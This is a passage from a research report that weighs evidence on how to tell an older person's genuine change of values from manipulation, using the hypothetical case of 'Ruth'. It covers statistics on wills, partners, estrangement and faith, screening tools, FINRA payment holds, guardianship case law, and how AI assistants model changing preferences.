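In a nationally representative sample of Australian probate records, final wills signed at 80 or older accounted for more than 75% of the money left to charity, and those signed within five years of death accounted for most of it. These are shares of money, so a few large estates could make up much of the total. A final will may also repeat a gift that its maker first included decades earlier. The American interviews partly address this problem because they record what people said about their earlier plans.

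Someone first naming a charity in their will at 81 is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. These figures are less useful if Ruth's new will favours her partner over her son, because they cover charitable gifts and not changes among individual heirs.

### New partners and late divorce

Korhonen, Lehto and Rissanen (2025), in *Widowhood mortality among married and cohabiting partners*, used Finland's national registers to follow people from 1995, when they were aged 40 to 65, until 2020. Of the 53,852 whose husband or wife died, 7.4% remarried, 10.8% moved in with someone new and 81.8% did neither. Their average age was about 54 at the start, so most were much younger than Ruth. Earlier research that the paper cites found that about a tenth of widows and a third of widowers formed a new union within ten years.

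The Finnish figures exclude couples who keep separate homes, same-sex couples, and unmarried couples sixteen or more years apart in age. Relatives may be especially suspicious when a new partner is much younger, so the figures omit some of the relationships most relevant to this report.

Hu and Coulter counted partners who live apart, using yearly interviews with 15,237 people aged 60 to 85, mostly from 2012 to 2023. About 3% of the women and 4% of the men had a steady partner who lived elsewhere. The table shows what happened to single people within a year.

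| Situation a year later | Single women | Single men |
|---|---|---|
| Still single | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Partner living elsewhere | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Married | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Living with a partner, unmarried | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Single women were about ten times as likely to start a relationship with someone they did not live with as to marry, so counting only weddings misses most new partners.

Only about one single woman in forty found a partner each year. If everyone had the same chance every year, about 11% of single women and 29% of single men would find one within five years. The true shares are probably lower, because some people find several partners and others never look. The figures also combine recently divorced women of 60 with widows of 81, whose chances are probably smaller.

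A new partner may therefore be stronger evidence of manipulation than a new charitable bequest. Its strength depends on how many victims have a new partner, which these surveys don't show. Relatives committed most of the confirmed financial abuse in the 1998 national study, so many cases may not have involved a new partner.

On average, new relationships seem to benefit older people slightly. Hu and Coulter compared the same people at different times and found that their mental health was slightly better after they went from being single to having a partner who lived elsewhere. Women's well-being improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Korhonen and colleagues found that widowed people who found a new partner had lower death rates than those who stayed single, though healthier people may find partners more easily. Neither result can show whether a particular partner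 is manipulative.

About 23% of people with a partner living elsewhere were single a year later, through either a break-up or a death. Ruth therefore has a reason to wait before leaving her partner the house, even if he is completely honest.

Late divorce is harder to count. The 18.3% of older Americans who were divorced or separated include people who divorced much earlier in life. In the British survey, 2.4% of married women and 1.4% of married men were no longer in that category a year later. These figures are a rough upper limit on the divorce rate, because they also include people whose spouse had died and some who were still married but whose spouse now lived elsewhere, for example in a care home.

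### Breaks with children

In *Maternal and paternal adverse childhood experiences and parent–child disconnectedness in later life*, Jessee and Hank (2026) examined 38,900 parents aged 50 and over in Europe and Israel. Over a period of up to 17 years, 6.6% of fathers and 5.5% of mothers reported at least one twelve-month spell without any contact with one of their children.

The true figures are probably higher, because interviews covered only the previous twelve months but could be two years apart. Jessee and Hank add that weak ties between parents and children are substantially more common in the United States. But the count covers many years, so the share of parents who lose contact with a child in any one year must be much smaller.

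Some of these breaks may stem from hardship in the parent's own childhood. The researchers asked about five kinds: physical abuse, emotional neglect, an absent parent, poverty and isolation from other children. Among mothers who reported none of these, 3.7% had lost contact with a child, compared with 13.4% of mothers who reported four or more. The figures for fathers were 4.6% and 13.7%. If Ruth stops speaking to her son at 80, soon after meeting a new partner, the relationship may already have been weak for decades because of what happened to her when she was eight.

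Adult children often start an estrangement from their parents. *Communication Surrounding Estrangement* lists betrayal, indifference and a lack of acceptance among their reasons, and some of the relationships involved abuse. In the American sample described in *From strain to estrangement*, none of the 191 estranged parents had willingly started the estrangement, while all 53 estranged adult children had. This split is too extreme to be a population rate and may reflect how the researchers defined estrangement. Still, Ruth's case seems less typical because she was the one who stopped answering, so it is reasonable to ask her why.

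According to *From family estrangement to empowered exits*, parents tend to blame an estrangement on outside events such as a divorce, while children tend to blame the parent's character or behaviour. In many of these cases, the parent is the one who was left. If people who are left generally look for an outside cause, Ruth's son might blame the church whatever had happened between them, while Ruth would talk about the bank passwords. The same article notes that in families with rigid beliefs, estrangement is likely to follow a challenge to political, moral or religious ideals. A late conversion can therefore cause a family break that nobody planned.

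It is less clear how often these breaks end. Some adult children get back in touch, find that nothing has changed and cut contact again. Jessee and Hank's count doesn't separate a single silent year from a permanent break, so Ruth's assistant can't use it to estimate how likely she is to make up with her son.

### Faith

Researchers know more about which way older people's faith changes than about how often it changes. For *Spiritual and Religious Change in Later Life* (2019), Bengtson, Silverstein and colleagues used surveys of 981 baby boomers from the Longitudinal Study of Generations, a 45-year panel study, and interviewed 70 people aged 65 to 95. Some had become more religious as they aged, some less, and others had not changed. They also found a "return to religion" among the baby boomers, which is roughly what Ruth does in her first history.

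Anderson, Garthwait and Vielle (2020), in *Spiritual and Religious Journeys Over the Lifecourse*, surveyed 152 older Americans who described themselves as spiritual or religious. Of these, 77% said they had grown closer to God or a higher power over time. Religious outlook had become more liberal for 32.2%, more conservative for 23.0% and more moderate for 17.8%. Most said they had become both more certain of their own beliefs and more accepting of other religions. The sample wasn't representative, and it left out anyone who had lost their faith completely. Participants were also describing changes over their whole lives, many of which may have happened well before old age.

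*Religious Factors and Hippocampal Atrophy in Late Life* (Owen, Hayward and colleagues, 2011), a brain study, also counted new religious commitments. It followed 268 people aged 58 and over for an average of about four and a half years. Each year, interviewers asked whether they were born-again Christians, meaning they had dedicated their lives to Jesus on a specific occasion. During the study, 22 people (8.2%) changed their answer from no to yes, and another 23 reported some other life-changing religious experience for the first time.

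Just under 2% of the sample became born-again each year, close to the rate at which single British women found a partner. But the participants were mostly Protestants from the southeastern United States, where people often talk about being born again, and some were recruited because they had major depression. Some of the 22 may also have been thinking of an event from their youth that they hadn't previously described in those words. The figure shows that late conversion is not extraordinary in a religious community, but not how often a lifelong atheist in a secular country starts going to church.

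### Whether values themselves change

People can change their wills without changing their values. A mother may want to use her money differently if her son asks for her passwords or her church's roof starts to leak, even though she cares about the same things as before. Psychologists who study values therefore ask people how important they consider broad goals such as security, pleasure, tradition and helping others.

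These values continue to change after early adulthood. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels, one of peace activists over 18 years and the other of the general population over 26 years. On average, people came to care modestly more about helping others and about order and tradition, and modestly less about success and power. Among the activists, for example, the importance of order and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. The study followed participants only into their forties, so these changes may not continue into old age.

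Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020. The oldest group contained 285 people born between 1925 and 1945, with an average age of 68 at the start. They found no average change in this group's values, while younger adults' values changed more.

An average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. To check for this, Leijen and colleagues ranked people by how much they cared about each value and compared the rankings in 2008 and 2020. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same place, and 0 would mean the 2008 ranking did not help predict the 2020 one. In the oldest group, the average correlation was 0.40, so people's places had changed considerably.

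Much of this movement may reflect inconsistent answers. In the whole sample, the average correlation was already down to 0.53 after one year and fell only to 0.44 after twelve, and people's values probably didn't change that much in the first year.

The researchers also compared each person's ranking of the nine values at the start and end of the study. Half of the oldest participants had a correlation above 0.73 between their two rankings, so their priorities stayed roughly the same. A quarter were below about 0.52, and one person scored −0.91, almost a complete reversal. That person may have changed profoundly or misunderstood the questions. Leijen and colleagues suggest that awareness of death may change some older people's values, but that cognitive decline may make their answers less reliable.

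The Dutch study has two limits that matter for Ruth. It didn't measure tradition, the value in this framework closest to religion. It also included only people who had answered all seven rounds of questions, about a quarter of the original sample. This excluded anyone who died, became seriously ill or lost touch with the researchers, and those people's values may have changed more.

The strongest evidence against late reversals being common comes from Australia. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 adults twice, two years apart. It estimated separate correlations for people who cared little about a value and people who cared about it a great deal. The table gives some examples.

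| Value | Low importance (20th percentile) | Middle | High importance (80th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Achievement | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Power over resources | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Caring for others | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Security of society | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For most values, the people who held a value most strongly were also the most stable in it. Caring and security were exceptions, perhaps because social norms encourage everyone to act on them. Lake and colleagues suggest that people strengthen an important value each time they act on it. If so, sixty years of weekly churchgoing would strengthen a person's religious values.

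This makes a sudden reversal of a core value rarer than a changed will. It would be more surprising for Ruth to renounce her faith after a lifetime of devotion than to become devout after never caring much about religion. A committed atheist's conversion would also be surprising. In Ruth's first history, however, she returns to a faith she grew up with, and it isn't clear that her deepest values changed.

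The Australian results are less certain for someone of Ruth's age because the oldest participants were 75 at the start and more than half of those who took the first survey dropped out. Lake and colleagues cite earlier research in which values shifted after life-changing events. Losing a husband may be such an event, so reversals may be more common among recent widows than in a general sample.

Many victims of manipulation may show no such reversal. Ruth's partner can manipulate her without changing what she cares about most. He can appeal to her existing loyalty to her friends, or keep asking until she is too tired to refuse.

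### Changes caused by brain disease

Some changes come from brain disease, such as frontotemporal dementia, rather than manipulation or reflection. Some people with temporal lobe epilepsy, which starts in the side of the brain, become intensely religious.

Owen and colleagues found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, shrank more over the following years in the 13 people who reported a life-changing religious experience at the start of the study. Those who became born-again or had such an experience during the study showed no significant difference. Owen and colleagues suggest that long-term stress might explain the shrinkage, but they call this speculative. Their results don't justify treating an older person's conversion as a symptom.

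Ordinary memory loss can coincide with changes to a will. People in the Health and Retirement Study who later left money to charity scored an average of 10.5 out of 20 on a word-recall test 17 to 18 years before they died. In their last two years, they averaged 7.3. People who left nothing to charity averaged 7.1, so the decline was not limited to donors. Because of this decline, James thinks legal protection for people making wills is especially appropriate near the end of life.

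If a medical check found that Ruth had such an illness, that wouldn't rule out manipulation, because the illness could also make her easier to pressure.

### Several changes at once

Ruth's son may be worried less by any one change than by so many happening within fourteen months. Multiplying the separate rates would show how rare the combination is only if the changes were independent. If about 2% of older people become born-again in a year and about 2.4% of single women find a partner, multiplying suggests that only about one in two thousand would do both. Including a break with a child and a new will would make the combination seem almost impossible.

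That calculation is valid only if the changes are independent, and they often aren't. Ruth meets her partner through the church, her son objects to her religion, and the quarrel gives her a reason to rewrite her will. Gifts and wills also tend to change together. James found that people who added a charity to their estate plans gave an average of $7,699 a year to charity afterwards, compared with $4,355 before. Herrmann and colleagues nonetheless treat a gift made alongside a new will as a marker.

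A manipulator can also cause several changes at once, for example by driving away a woman's son and then asking her for money. The surveys counted each kind of change separately, so they can't show whether the combination is more common among victims. Finding out how one change led to the next would help more.

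## How well screening and protective intervention tell exploitation from free choice

An assistant also needs to know how often people exploit older adults, and whether anyone has found a reliable way to tell exploitation from free choice. Doctors, banks and social workers have spent decades trying to tell the two apart, using checklists, questionnaires, investigations and delayed payments. As a last resort, a court puts someone else in charge of the person's affairs.

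### How common exploitation is

Financial exploitation means taking or using someone's money or property illegally or improperly. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 5% and 17% of people aged 60 and over experience it in a given year, and that Americans lose about $28.3 billion to it annually. *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale* (Weissberger, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about one in twenty, at the bottom of that range.

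Whether a survey counts a gift as exploitation depends largely on what people are asked. Weissberger and colleagues asked 1,281 older Israelis whether, since the age of 50, they had felt that someone took advantage of them financially, and whether anyone they knew had felt this about them. The researchers counted a yes to either question as exploitation, which gave a rate of 20.4%. In her first history, Ruth might have to say yes to the second question once her son heard about the $40,000, and the researchers would then have counted her gift for the roof as exploitation.

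The Health and Retirement Study asks only about fraud. In 2008, 5.0% of those who answered said they had been a victim in the previous five years, and in 2022, 10.2% did. Leguizamon and colleagues point out that the question was vague, so some people may have counted attempts that failed.

These totals also combine exploitation by strangers with exploitation by people the victim knows. Strangers commit about 51% of financial exploitation, and friends and family about 34%, according to *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* (Yang, Hackett and colleagues, 2025). The 1998 study behind California's law on carers gave relatives a far larger share, but it counted cases that protective agencies had confirmed, and some of those agencies don't investigate strangers. If friends and family account for a third of the 5% to 17%, they exploit very roughly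 2% to 6% of older people a year. That range is more relevant to Ruth's partner than the overall figure, though it combines separate studies and covers theft as well as pressure.

Reported losses have risen quickly. In 2025, Americans over 60 reported to the FBI's internet crime centre that they had lost more than $7.7 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission received reports of about $3 billion in losses from people aged 60 and over that year. According to UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors*, the commission thought the true figure, including unreported cases, could be anywhere from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, so the actual total is unknown.

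Only 6% of the older people who reported fraud to the Commission had lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the money lost. An assistant that closely checked only transfers of that size would rarely trouble anyone and might still prevent much of the damage. However, it would not have checked Ruth's $40,000, and a thief can take $100,000 in small amounts over time.

Few cases of financial exploitation reach the authorities. *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment* describes a New York State study that interviewed 4,156 older residents or people answering for them, and collected case counts from 292 agencies. For every case that had reached social services, the police or the courts, the interviews revealed about 44 that had not. Agency files therefore cover a small and probably unrepresentative share of victims.

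Pressure over wills is even harder to count. Herrmann and colleagues cite a decades-old Canadian survey of just over 2,000 older people in which 0.4%, or about eight people, reported attempts to influence their will. Because the question covered attempts, the figure could include a parent whose daughter asked for the house and accepted a refusal. It would also miss anyone who had come to think of the new will as her own idea. In an Irish survey, more than 10% of nursing home staff said they had seen either a solicitor visit a resident who lacked capacity or someone put undue pressure on a resident to change a will. Several staff may have described the same resident, so this doesn't show how many residents were under pressure. The researchers also warned that staff can't always tell coercion from reasonable persuasion.

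### The checklists

Several groups of doctors, lawyers and social workers have condensed the markers of undue influence into short models that are easy to remember. Herrmann and colleagues collect six, including the four-part test that many American courts use. Three others are easy to apply to Ruth.

| Model | What it tells the professional to look for |
|---|---|
| SCAM | Susceptibility of the victim; a confidential relationship; active procurement of assets; monetary loss |
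| IDEAL | Isolation; dependency; emotional manipulation or exploitation of a weakness; acquiescence; loss |
| CULT | Keeping the person unaware; controlling her time and surroundings; creating dependency; suppressing old behaviour and attitudes and creating new ones; allowing no criticism |

Some of these items fit any large gift. If Ruth gives away $40,000, she loses that money whether or not she wanted to give it, so "loss" doesn't distinguish her two histories. Isolation is only slightly better. In the first history she has stopped speaking to her son but has lunch with a roomful of people every week, and a social worker who heard only from the son might well mark her as isolated. The CULT model is more promising because it concentrates on what the influencer does, but a convert's family would also see new attitudes replace old ones in any conversion.

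A 2014 California statute defined undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A team led by Quinn then designed a screening form for the state's adult protective services, drawing on published research, focus groups and interviews with experts. The worker ticks boxes under four headings: the client's vulnerability, the influencer's power, the tactics, and an unfair outcome.

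To be trustworthy, such a form should be reliable, meaning that two workers who assess the same person reach the same result, and valid, meaning that the result matches what really happened. Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2021 that nobody had tested either property in California's tool or in any other formal assessment of undue influence. That still appears to be true in late 2026.

Validity is hard to test because researchers would need cases in which they already knew the truth, and that can be hard to establish even in court, where two trials reached different conclusions about Anna Rea. Reliability would be much easier to test, because two caseworkers could fill in the form separately for fifty clients and compare their answers. If they often disagreed about whether an outcome was "unfair", as the experiments on the true self suggest they might, the form would be recording the workers'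 opinions of the gift.

Experts also disagree about how to use the markers. A task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association, a body of specialists in mental health in old age, suggested that undue influence is more likely the more red flags there are. This is true only if the flags are separate pieces of evidence, and most of the reasons for suspecting Rita Rea were not. Plotkin and colleagues think doctors have no special skill in interpreting a pattern of changed wills. Herrmann and colleagues recommend that doctors concentrate on susceptibility, meaning whether the person's mental and physical state would make it hard for her to decide for herself under pressure. A doctor who does this can tell a court that Ruth would be easy to pressure, but not that anyone pressured her.

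A social worker can still use the checklists as a reminder to ask who drives Ruth to appointments, who answers her phone and whether she ever sees anyone alone. An untested checklist does little harm if a tick leads only to such a question, but it is a poor reason to stop a payment.

### Questionnaires that researchers have tested

The Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale is better supported. It has 17 scored questions, and a higher total means greater risk. Lichtenberg and colleagues began with 34 questions about people's financial circumstances and relationships, and kept those that distinguished victims from other people. Their sample contained 78 Americans over 60 who said they had been exploited and 164 who did not. The researchers checked 40 of the 78 cases against bank and credit card statements, and the rest by asking further questions.

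The researchers measured the scale's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen victim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-victim. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The scale scored 0.814, which is probably too high because the researchers had picked the questions that worked best on those same people. In a later study of 114 other people, the AUC was 0.68, with a margin of error from 0.57 to 0.79. Campbell and Lichtenberg (2020), in *A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation*, cut the scale to nine questions and reported an AUC of 0.778, but they developed the short version on people from the original research.

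Some of their participants had come for financial coaching after a scam or theft. People who have just lost money are likely to say they worry about money, so the scale may partly measure the after-effects of exploitation. A better test is to ask people the questions first and see who is exploited later. Leguizamon and colleagues did this with a related six-question scale, checking which of 304 Americans who had answered it in 2018 reported fraud in 2022.

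| Score in 2018 | People | Later reported fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 103 | 2 |
| Middle | 105 | 5 |
| High | 96 | 12 |

If a high score counts as a warning, the scale flagged 12 of the 19 victims, a sensitivity of 63%, and cleared 201 of the 285 other people, a specificity of 71%. A high score roughly doubled the odds of later fraud, although most people with high scores reported no fraud. This is evidence that a few questions can identify people at greater risk. But with only 19 victims, a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably, and the participants' average age was 62.

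These scales measure how exposed a person is to exploitation, not whether she has freely chosen to make a particular payment, so even a perfect version would not answer the question about Ruth. The longer scale includes questions about whether money has strained a relationship with a relative or friend, and how likely it is that someone wants to take or use the person's money without permission. The Ruth who wants to mend the roof has just fallen out with a son who demanded her bank passwords, so she might answer yes to the first and "very likely" to the second. A Ruth whose partner has spent a year winning her over may tell the interviewer that nobody is after her money and that she has never felt so well looked after. The scale could therefore give her a lower score than the first Ruth, who is choosing more freely.

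The scale also rates the person rather than the payment, so the score is the same for a gift to the church, a cruise or a new boiler. In the Israeli sample, people with lower incomes and more illnesses scored higher. An assistant that used the scale to decide whose payments to question would question poor and sick people more often, whatever the payment was for.

Broader screening for mistreatment can miss most cases. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared a ten-question screener with a 56-question interview in 3,157 Chinese Americans aged 60 and over. The screener missed 365 (57.3%) of the 637 people who reported some form of mistreatment in the interview.

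| Type of mistreatment | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 42.7% | 91.9% |
| Psychological | 72.9% | 91.1% |
| Physical | 63.6% | 86.7% |
| Financial exploitation | 34.6% | 86.9% |
| Neglect | 14.1% | 84.8% |

A positive result on the screener multiplies the odds of financial exploitation by about 2.6, but a negative result reduces them by only a quarter, so a doctor learns very little when the ten quick questions raise no concerns. The detailed interview used to check the screener also relied on people's own accounts, so a woman who hid the pressure from both interviewers, or didn't recognise it as pressure, would count as correctly cleared.

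### What protective services find

In the United States, people who suspect that someone is exploiting an older adult can report it to adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse. Every state has a programme, but the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) notes that the programmes share no uniform definition of whom they serve. Age alone would make Ruth eligible in California, Texas and thirteen other states. Most of the rest also require a disability or similar vulnerability, so a healthy woman of 81 may not qualify.

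According to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, the agencies received 1,531,766 reports nationwide in the year to September 2023 and screened out 42.2% of them without an investigation. Professionals made most of the reports that were investigated, relatives made 13.6%, and the older or disabled people themselves made only 4.7%. Investigators looked into the circumstances of 876,236 people and found enough evidence to substantiate the allegation for 303,338 of them, or 34.6%. For the rest, the result was unsubstantiated or inconclusive.

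The roughly two-thirds of investigations that ended without confirmation included every type of case, so that share can't be read as a false positive rate for exploitation. More than half of the investigations concerned self-neglect, such as an old man living alone who had stopped eating or washing, where there may be no manipulator to find. Only 23.7% involved exploitation of any kind. The overall confirmation rate could be the same whether investigators confirmed most of the exploitation cases or hardly any.

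An unsubstantiated case of exploitation may still be real. The victim may deny it out of shame, or because the abuser is in the next room. States set their own standards of evidence, and agencies have limited time, with roughly 97 investigations a year for each full-time hotline or field worker. If investigators confirm 35 of a hundred reports, anywhere from none to all of the other 65 could be genuine choices, and only careful follow-up could show how many. The confirmed cases need checking too, because investigators, like judges, can mistake a romance for a swindle.

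A report is a request to investigate, not a finding of manipulation. If a bank clerk reports Ruth's transfer and the investigator visits her, hears about the roof and closes the case, the system has worked, even though the visit was embarrassing. The report counts as a false positive here only if someone decides that the wish isn't Ruth's own.

Investigations usually lead to modest action. Agencies are supposed to draw up a plan of services with the client's agreement, and only 45.6% of confirmed victims received any services. The first federal regulations for protective services date from 2024, according to Legis1. So protective services may miss or fail to help many more people than they wrongly override. But intervention can occasionally do serious harm, as when Delores Davidson lost her house after her cousin's family complained about Stephen Gungl.

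### Holding back a payment

Brokers can act faster under Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. The rule lets them delay a payment from the account of anyone aged 65 or over if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer. It also applies to younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their interests. Its definition of exploitation includes gaining control of a person's money through undue influence, so it covers the pressure in Ruth's second history even if her partner never lies.

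FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), published in January, proposed letting firms hold payments for much longer and adding a new rule, 2166, for customers of any age whom a fraudster may have targeted. FINRA (2026) doubled the maximum delay under the new rule and filed the revised version with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 13 August. The Commission does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. The table compares these rules with two others.

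| Rule | Customers | Ground for delay | Longest delay without further action by an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 today | 65 and over, or impaired | Reasonable belief of exploitation | 55 business days |
| Rule 2165 as proposed | The same | The same | 145 business days |
| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Any adult | Reasonable belief of fraud | 10 business days |
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Mutual fund investors 65 and over, or impaired | Reasonable belief of exploitation | 25 business days |
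| British payment rules since October 2024 | Anyone making a payment | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty | 4 business days |

The House of Representatives passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act in June 2026 by 414 votes to 2, according to EIN Presswire's *House Passes Committee Bill to Combat Financial Fraud and Scams*. The Senate passed it without objection in November and sent it to the president. If he signs it, mutual fund companies that use the power it gives them will have to ask customers to name a trusted contact.

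Since October 2024, British banks have been able to take up to four business days to complete a payment if they need time to contact the customer or the police. Before that, they had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day. When they delay a payment, they must normally tell the customer why, and they must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. Since the same month, banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money from one British account to another. This gives banks a financial reason to delay doubtful payments, since they may have to pay for a scam they miss but lose much less by annoying an honest customer. The rules are less help with Ruth's partner, because he can wear her down without fraud or dishonesty.

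A short delay helps mainly by removing the urgency. FINRA describes the proposed delay for fraud as a "speed bump", and cites the FBI's advice to pause because scammers rely on urgency and isolation. Even Britain's four-day delay would last past the Friday deadline set by Ruth's partner. But he answers her phone, so a bank that calls her usual number may end up explaining its concerns to him.

A long delay is harder to justify. Fifty-five business days is eleven weeks, and 145 is close to seven months, half the time in which Ruth found her church and her partner. Under the proposal, a firm could extend a hold past 55 days only if it still believed exploitation was taking place and had followed up with the authority it had reported to without getting an answer. So the customer could wait longer because an office was slow, even though the evidence against her friend was no stronger.

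FINRA has a serious reason for proposing longer holds. If a firm has to release the money in the middle of an investigation, a correct finding may come too late to help, and protective services told FINRA that investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of firms said they had failed to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Among firms with slower matters, 59% said these took 51 to 100 days on average. FINRA also concluded that most matters already end within the present limit, so the longest holds should be uncommon.

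The industry was divided over the proposal. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, told the regulator that firms should be able to act on red flags without imposing "months-long freezes" on investors who had done nothing wrong, InvestmentNews reported. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wanted to go further than FINRA and explicitly require firms to delay suspicious payments, which is now optional. A requirement would protect more victims, but firms afraid of being sued for missing a fraud would probably delay more genuine payments too.

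FINRA acknowledged that some customers would feel a hold's imposition on their autonomy outweighed its protection, and that a delay could make them miss time-sensitive opportunities. It said it could not estimate the size of these harms. Its analysis also does not estimate how often firms' suspicions were right. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the current 55-day limit is too short or too long.

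The safeguards on holds are stronger than the evidence for using them. A firm that places a hold must let ordinary bills through, keep records, train its staff and leave the decision to designated people. It must also tell the customer and her trusted contact, unless it suspects one of them of involvement in the exploitation. A trusted contact is someone the customer has named for the firm to call if it is worried, and has no power over the account. About 42% of investors have named one, and 81% of those who haven't don't remember being asked.

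When someone's life has changed, their trusted contact can be the wrong person to call. If Ruth named her son after her husband's death, the firm would call him about her gift to the church, even though she is avoiding him. If she has since replaced him with her partner, the firm would warn the man it should be worried about. An assistant could ask her once a year, when no payment is pending, whom she would want it to call. A neighbour with no stake in her money would be better than either man.

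### When relatives object to a new partner

A court can go further than a bank. Under guardianship, which California calls conservatorship for adults, a judge gives someone else legal control over a person's money, care or both. Relatives who dislike a new partner sometimes ask for it because it lets them stop the gifts and perhaps the visits. Guardianship is the most complete form of override, and it can also expose people to abuse by their guardians. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported hundreds of allegations of such abuse over two decades. In 20 closed cases it examined, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people.

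In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires courts to assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to decide. Ruth's son therefore could not prove incapacity merely by showing that $40,000 is too much for a church roof, or that her partner is a fool. He would need medical evidence of an impairment, and evidence that it prevented her from understanding or weighing this particular decision.

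In *PC v City of York Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal applied the rule to a woman with learning difficulties who wanted to live with her husband, a convicted sex offender. A judge had found her capable of marrying but not of deciding whether to live with him. The appeal judges recognised the danger but overturned that finding, because an unwise choice of husband did not prove that she was unable to choose.

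That rule could leave Ruth without protection in her second history, since her mind may be sound. English judges have kept an older power for such cases. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a council alleged that a man living with his elderly parents had bullied them, restricted their visitors and pressed them to put their house in his name. The Act didn't cover the parents because they had capacity, but the Court of Appeal held that a judge could still step in when coercion or undue influence had taken away an adult's ability to decide freely. Judges prefer to use this power to restore that ability, for example by ordering the son to let visitors in. If Ruth turned out to be happy with her partner, an order of that kind would do her little harm, but an order handing her money to her son would do her much more.

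Relatives who suspect manipulation are sometimes right. In *Re BU* (2021), a daughter asked the English Court of Protection to keep her 70-year-old mother away from a younger man whose convictions included blackmail. The mother wanted to enter a civil partnership with him. After hearing evidence about how he had come to control her, the judge barred him from contacting her. The daughter's case rested on much more than her dislike of him, and the court could question everyone while the mother was alive. Even so, the mother lost a relationship she said she wanted, and it is hard to know what she would have thought of the decision if she had first been free of him.

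California's statute comes closer to letting a court act on influence alone. A judge may appoint a conservator for someone who is substantially unable to manage her finances or to resist fraud or undue influence. But the evidence must be clear and convincing, isolated acts of carelessness with money are not enough, and the judge must consider less restrictive alternatives. Under these rules, Ruth should not lose control of her affairs because of her gift, though a hurried temporary order could still freeze them for weeks.

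### *Katz* and the adult converts

An earlier version of the California statute was much looser. It allowed a conservatorship over anyone who, because of advanced age, illness or any other cause, was "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". In 1977 the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church, aged 21 to 26, used it to seek temporary custody so that deprogrammers could try to talk their children out of the church.

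The parents' experts described sudden personality changes, poor memory and childlike behaviour, and blamed coercive persuasion by the church. The converts' own experts found them normal. The trial judge spoke of the love between parent and child, and said that a child is still a child even when the parent is 90 and the child 60. He gave the parents custody for thirty days.

In *Katz v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal overturned the orders. The judges thought the words about artful and designing persons were too vague to justify taking away an adult's liberty. They also saw that a court could not decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed the converts' lives without questioning the faith itself. The state could not hand a believer over for treatment because of what he had come to believe unless he was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for basic needs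 such as food and shelter.

This was a sound decision on the evidence, because the experts' signs of coercion too closely resembled descriptions of a fervent young convert. But it did not show that the five had joined freely. One of them, Barbara Underwood, later left the church and wrote a book about it with her mother, whom the subtitle describes as having fought to free her. Someone's later gratitude to her rescuers is good evidence that overriding her choice did her some good. It isn't conclusive, since deprogramming is also intense persuasion, and Underwood was judging the church by the values she held after deprogramming.

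The converts in *Katz* were young and healthy, so the court didn't have to consider dementia, dependence on a carer or a lifetime's savings. Their parents also didn't stand to inherit anything by winning. If Ruth's son brought a similar case today, a judge would have more reason both to order a medical examination and to ask what the son had to gain.

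## How AI systems treat a user whose values have changed

Courts, banks and social workers usually meet someone like Ruth after other people have begun to worry about her. An AI assistant may already hold years of her payments, letters and appointments from before her values changed. Those records can help it detect a problem, but they can also make a genuine change look like a hacked account or confusion in old age.

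### Learning from the past or obeying the present

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods for making AI systems act on people's preferences treat those preferences as fixed. This assumption causes problems whether the assistant relies on Ruth's past behavior or her current requests.

Suppose the assistant relies on what Ruth did before. Six years of bank statements contain no gift to any church, so a $40,000 transfer to one looks more like a mistake or a theft than a choice of hers. But the statements can't show whether she has made a mistake or changed her mind. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal proof that nobody can infer both what a person prefers and how rational she is from her behaviour without adding value judgments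 of their own. The assistant will treat the gift as an error if its developer assumes that Ruth's preferences are stable, and as a new preference if the developer assumes that she is rational, even if her partner wore her down.

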